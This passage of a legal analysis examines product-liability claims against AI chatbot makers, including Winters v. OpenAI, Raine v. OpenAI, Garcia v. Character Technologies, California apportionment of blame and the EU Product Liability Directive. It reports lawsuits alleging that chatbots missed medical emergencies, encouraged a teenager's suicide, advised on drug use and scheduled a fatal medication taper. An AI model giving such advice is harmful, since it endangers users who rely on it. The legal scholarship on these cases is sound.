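A missing guardrail is much better evidence in an injury case than in device law, where a critic has to argue that it shows what the maker intended. The plaintiff in an injury case only has to show that a reasonable guardrail would have made the product safer. Winters's lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for song lyrics and instructions for making poison. OpenAI could therefore build refusals, but lyrics are easier to recognise than the signs of a blood clot in someone who has reported many other symptoms.

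The lawyers also cite a study of 960 responses to 60 written cases, in which ChatGPT Health missed more than half of the acute emergencies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health six months after Winters fell ill, so the study is weak evidence about the model he used.

scenarica, in *The Warning Label*, a newsletter, reports OpenAI's public reply. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT was never designed to replace a healthcare provider and that the terms of service warn users not to rely on it as their sole source of medical guidance. That explains what OpenAI intended, but Winters alleges that he used the product in a "reasonably foreseeable manner", which doesn't depend on OpenAI's intentions. Hansen, in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, cites a survey that supports him on this point. About a third of Americans who had checked symptoms with AI said they would skip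 or delay care if it told them care was unnecessary.

OpenAI's better arguments rest on the facts. Winters received early advice to see a doctor, his wife is a registered nurse, and people around him urged him to get help. A jury could find that he was partly to blame, or that another warning would have made no difference.

Other families have brought similar claims. Sam Nelson's family sued OpenAI in May 2026 over his fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on taking drugs. OpenAI may have a stronger misuse argument in that case, because it has invited people to ask about test results but never about recreational drugs. But it is easy to foresee that young people will ask about drugs. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death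 Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

### The misuse defence

OpenAI set out the misuse defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life in April 2025. Their amended complaint includes the first four claims on Winters's list, which cover product liability and negligence.

In its filed answer, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that it had any cause, to Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that OpenAI accused him of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for purposes related to self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also cited a clause in its terms under which users agree not to rely on the output "as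 a sole source of truth or factual information", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*.

In its answer, OpenAI alleged misuse, but it also denied that ChatGPT caused the death, pointed to suicidal thoughts Adam had had for years before using it, and said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that largely shields online platforms from suits over what other people post, as 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports. That law is an awkward fit for a chatbot, which generates its own answers. OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), did not mention misuse but said the complaint quoted selected parts of chats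 that needed more context.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The five labels in OpenAI's answer differ greatly in their legal effect in California. Under the state's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it therefore counts as the sole cause of the harm. Showing that a use was unauthorised or unintended doesn't meet that test. A company's rule against a particular use, such as conversations about self-harm, can even hurt the defence, because it is evidence that the company foresaw that use.

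The rules may still help OpenAI in other ways. Breaking them could count towards a user's share of the blame, although California judges a child's care against that of a child of the same age and experience. The referrals to crisis resources could help show that the company took reasonable care, which would help more against a negligence claim than against a design-defect claim.

When Winters fell ill, according to his complaint, OpenAI's policy restricted giving medical advice to other people. The company did not extend the policy to personalised advice for users themselves until October 2025, three months later. If that is right, he broke no rule by asking about his own dizziness.

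No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence in a chatbot case yet. OpenAI made a related argument in September 2026, when a woman sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned. Foreseeing one person's crime is much harder than foreseeing that people will ask about their symptoms, so a win for OpenAI there would have little bearing on Winters.

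### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products, so AI companies have argued that their chatbots are not products. The leading ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using the company's companion chatbots. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the design-defect claim go ahead. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as an extension of courts' earlier approach to the design of social media platforms.

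The judge treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, not ideas or expressions within it. That distinction is hard to apply to medical advice. ChatGPT's memory and the lack of an emergency stop look like features of the app, but a sentence telling Winters that his groin pain was harmless looks like expression. His lawyers therefore have good reason to emphasise the features.

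*Garcia* is limited as a precedent. The judge was deciding whether the case could proceed, so she assumed the mother's allegations were true. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that she refused to let the company appeal early. The case then settled, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

A California court is handling many of the state lawsuits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which should eventually produce rulings on the same questions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. His decision, which Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes, concerned the overlap with the state cases and did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

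State governments can avoid part of this dispute by suing over what the company told consumers. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, and the alleged harms include dangerous medical advice (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits may lead to penalties or changes to the product, but an injured person usually still has to bring a separate claim for compensation.

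### Splitting the blame

Several parties may have contributed to one injury. Suppose a hospital buys a triage app from a company that built it on another company's model, and the app ranks a sick child too low.

| Party | What it might have to answer for | What it might say in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model overlooks patients' ages, which testing would have revealed | The app builder chose a use that needed more testing |
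| App builder | It sold the app for triage without testing it on children | The model changed in an update that nobody announced |
| Hospital | It stopped having a nurse check the ranking | The builder's instructions said that no check was necessary |
| Clinician | He followed a ranking that a careful clinician would have questioned | The hospital gave him no time to check |
| Patient or parent | They ignored clear advice to seek urgent care | The app had told them they could wait |

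In California, a jury can divide the blame for an injury among the injured person, the AI company and the business that used its product. Suppose an injured adult has $600,000 in medical costs and lost income and $400,000 in pain and suffering. The jury puts 20% of the blame on him, 50% on a chatbot company and 30% on a clinic. He recovers 80% of the total, or $800,000.

The company and the clinic are each responsible for the full $480,000 that remains of his financial losses, so he can collect it from whichever can pay. For pain and suffering, each owes only its own share of the $400,000, which is $200,000 for the company and $120,000 for the clinic. If the clinic has no money or insurance, the company pays $680,000 and he doesn't receive the clinic's $120,000. A company can therefore have to pay most of the damages even if its share of the blame is modest.

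Contracts can move these costs between businesses. A chatbot company can require a hospital to reimburse it for claims that arise from medical use, and a hospital with enough bargaining power can demand the reverse. But if a small clinic agrees to reimburse the company, the company can recover only what the clinic or its insurer can pay.

A company has a much harder time using a contract against the injured person. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer's contractual limits on its liability did not protect it from a strict liability claim. A contract term against relying on the output may help a company argue that a user was careless, but it probably can't block a claim for a defective product. It has even less effect on a claim by a patient who never agreed to it.

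### Europe's new liability rules

EU legislation has settled some of the questions that US courts are still arguing about. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A chatbot launched earlier could come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it.

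A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its presentation, its instructions and its "reasonably foreseeable use". According to the recitals, this use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company therefore can't escape liability just by listing everything its chatbot might get wrong.

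Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm. If a third party contributed, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount but can try to recover part of it from the third party. A contract can't exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The modifier can avoid liability for a defect in a part that the modification did not affect. The maker of a defective component, which can include an AI model, may be liable alongside the company that built it into a product. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from that company's design or instructions.

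The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely.

Chatbot makers may still argue that the directive doesn't cover bad advice, because under its recitals information is not a product. In *Krone*, a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot uses software to generate each answer, and the fault may lie in that software. The Court has not yet decided how much this difference matters.

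The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover missing out on a job because an employer used a chatbot to rank applicants. Someone in that position has to rely on other laws, such as discrimination law.

### The clinic's newborn

Suppose the chatbot ranks the message about the feverish newborn near the bottom, a nurse reads it four hours later, and the delay leaves the child with a permanent injury.

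| | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Does the maker's declaration protect it? | Not if the clinic's use was reasonably foreseeable | Not if the use was reasonably foreseeable and the chatbot lacked the safety people can expect |
| Does the clinic's fault reduce what the company owes the child? | Not for financial losses; for pain and suffering, the company owes only its share | No, but the company can try to recover money from the clinic |
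| Can the company's terms defeat the child's claim? | Very unlikely, because the child never agreed to them | No |

In California, the family's easier claim is against the clinic. The clinic owed the child a duty of care, and off-label doctrine wouldn't excuse its use of an untested chatbot to decide whose message a nurse read first.

A claim against the chatbot company would be harder. The child never used the chatbot, but California has allowed bystanders to bring strict liability claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). The family would have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product and that the company should have expected customers to use it to decide which patients wait. The company would reply that triaging babies is not a foreseeable use of an office assistant. It could also try to show that the nurse would have reached the message just as late without the ranking,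 so the chatbot did not cause the injury.

In the EU, the clinic probably wouldn't become a manufacturer, because it pasted messages into the chatbot without modifying or supplying it. The clinic could still have a provider's duties under the AI Act, because changing a system's purpose can be enough to create them. The family would sue the clinic for carelessness under national law. If the clinic had paid a developer to turn the chatbot into a triage tool, the developer could be liable as a manufacturer.

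The chatbot company would be the manufacturer in either case. Even if all its documents excluded triage, that would be only part of the evidence on what safety people could expect. A court would also consider how easily the company could have foreseen the clinic's use, and might ask why a chatbot that could process the words "three weeks old" and "fever" did not flag that message for the nurse to look at first.
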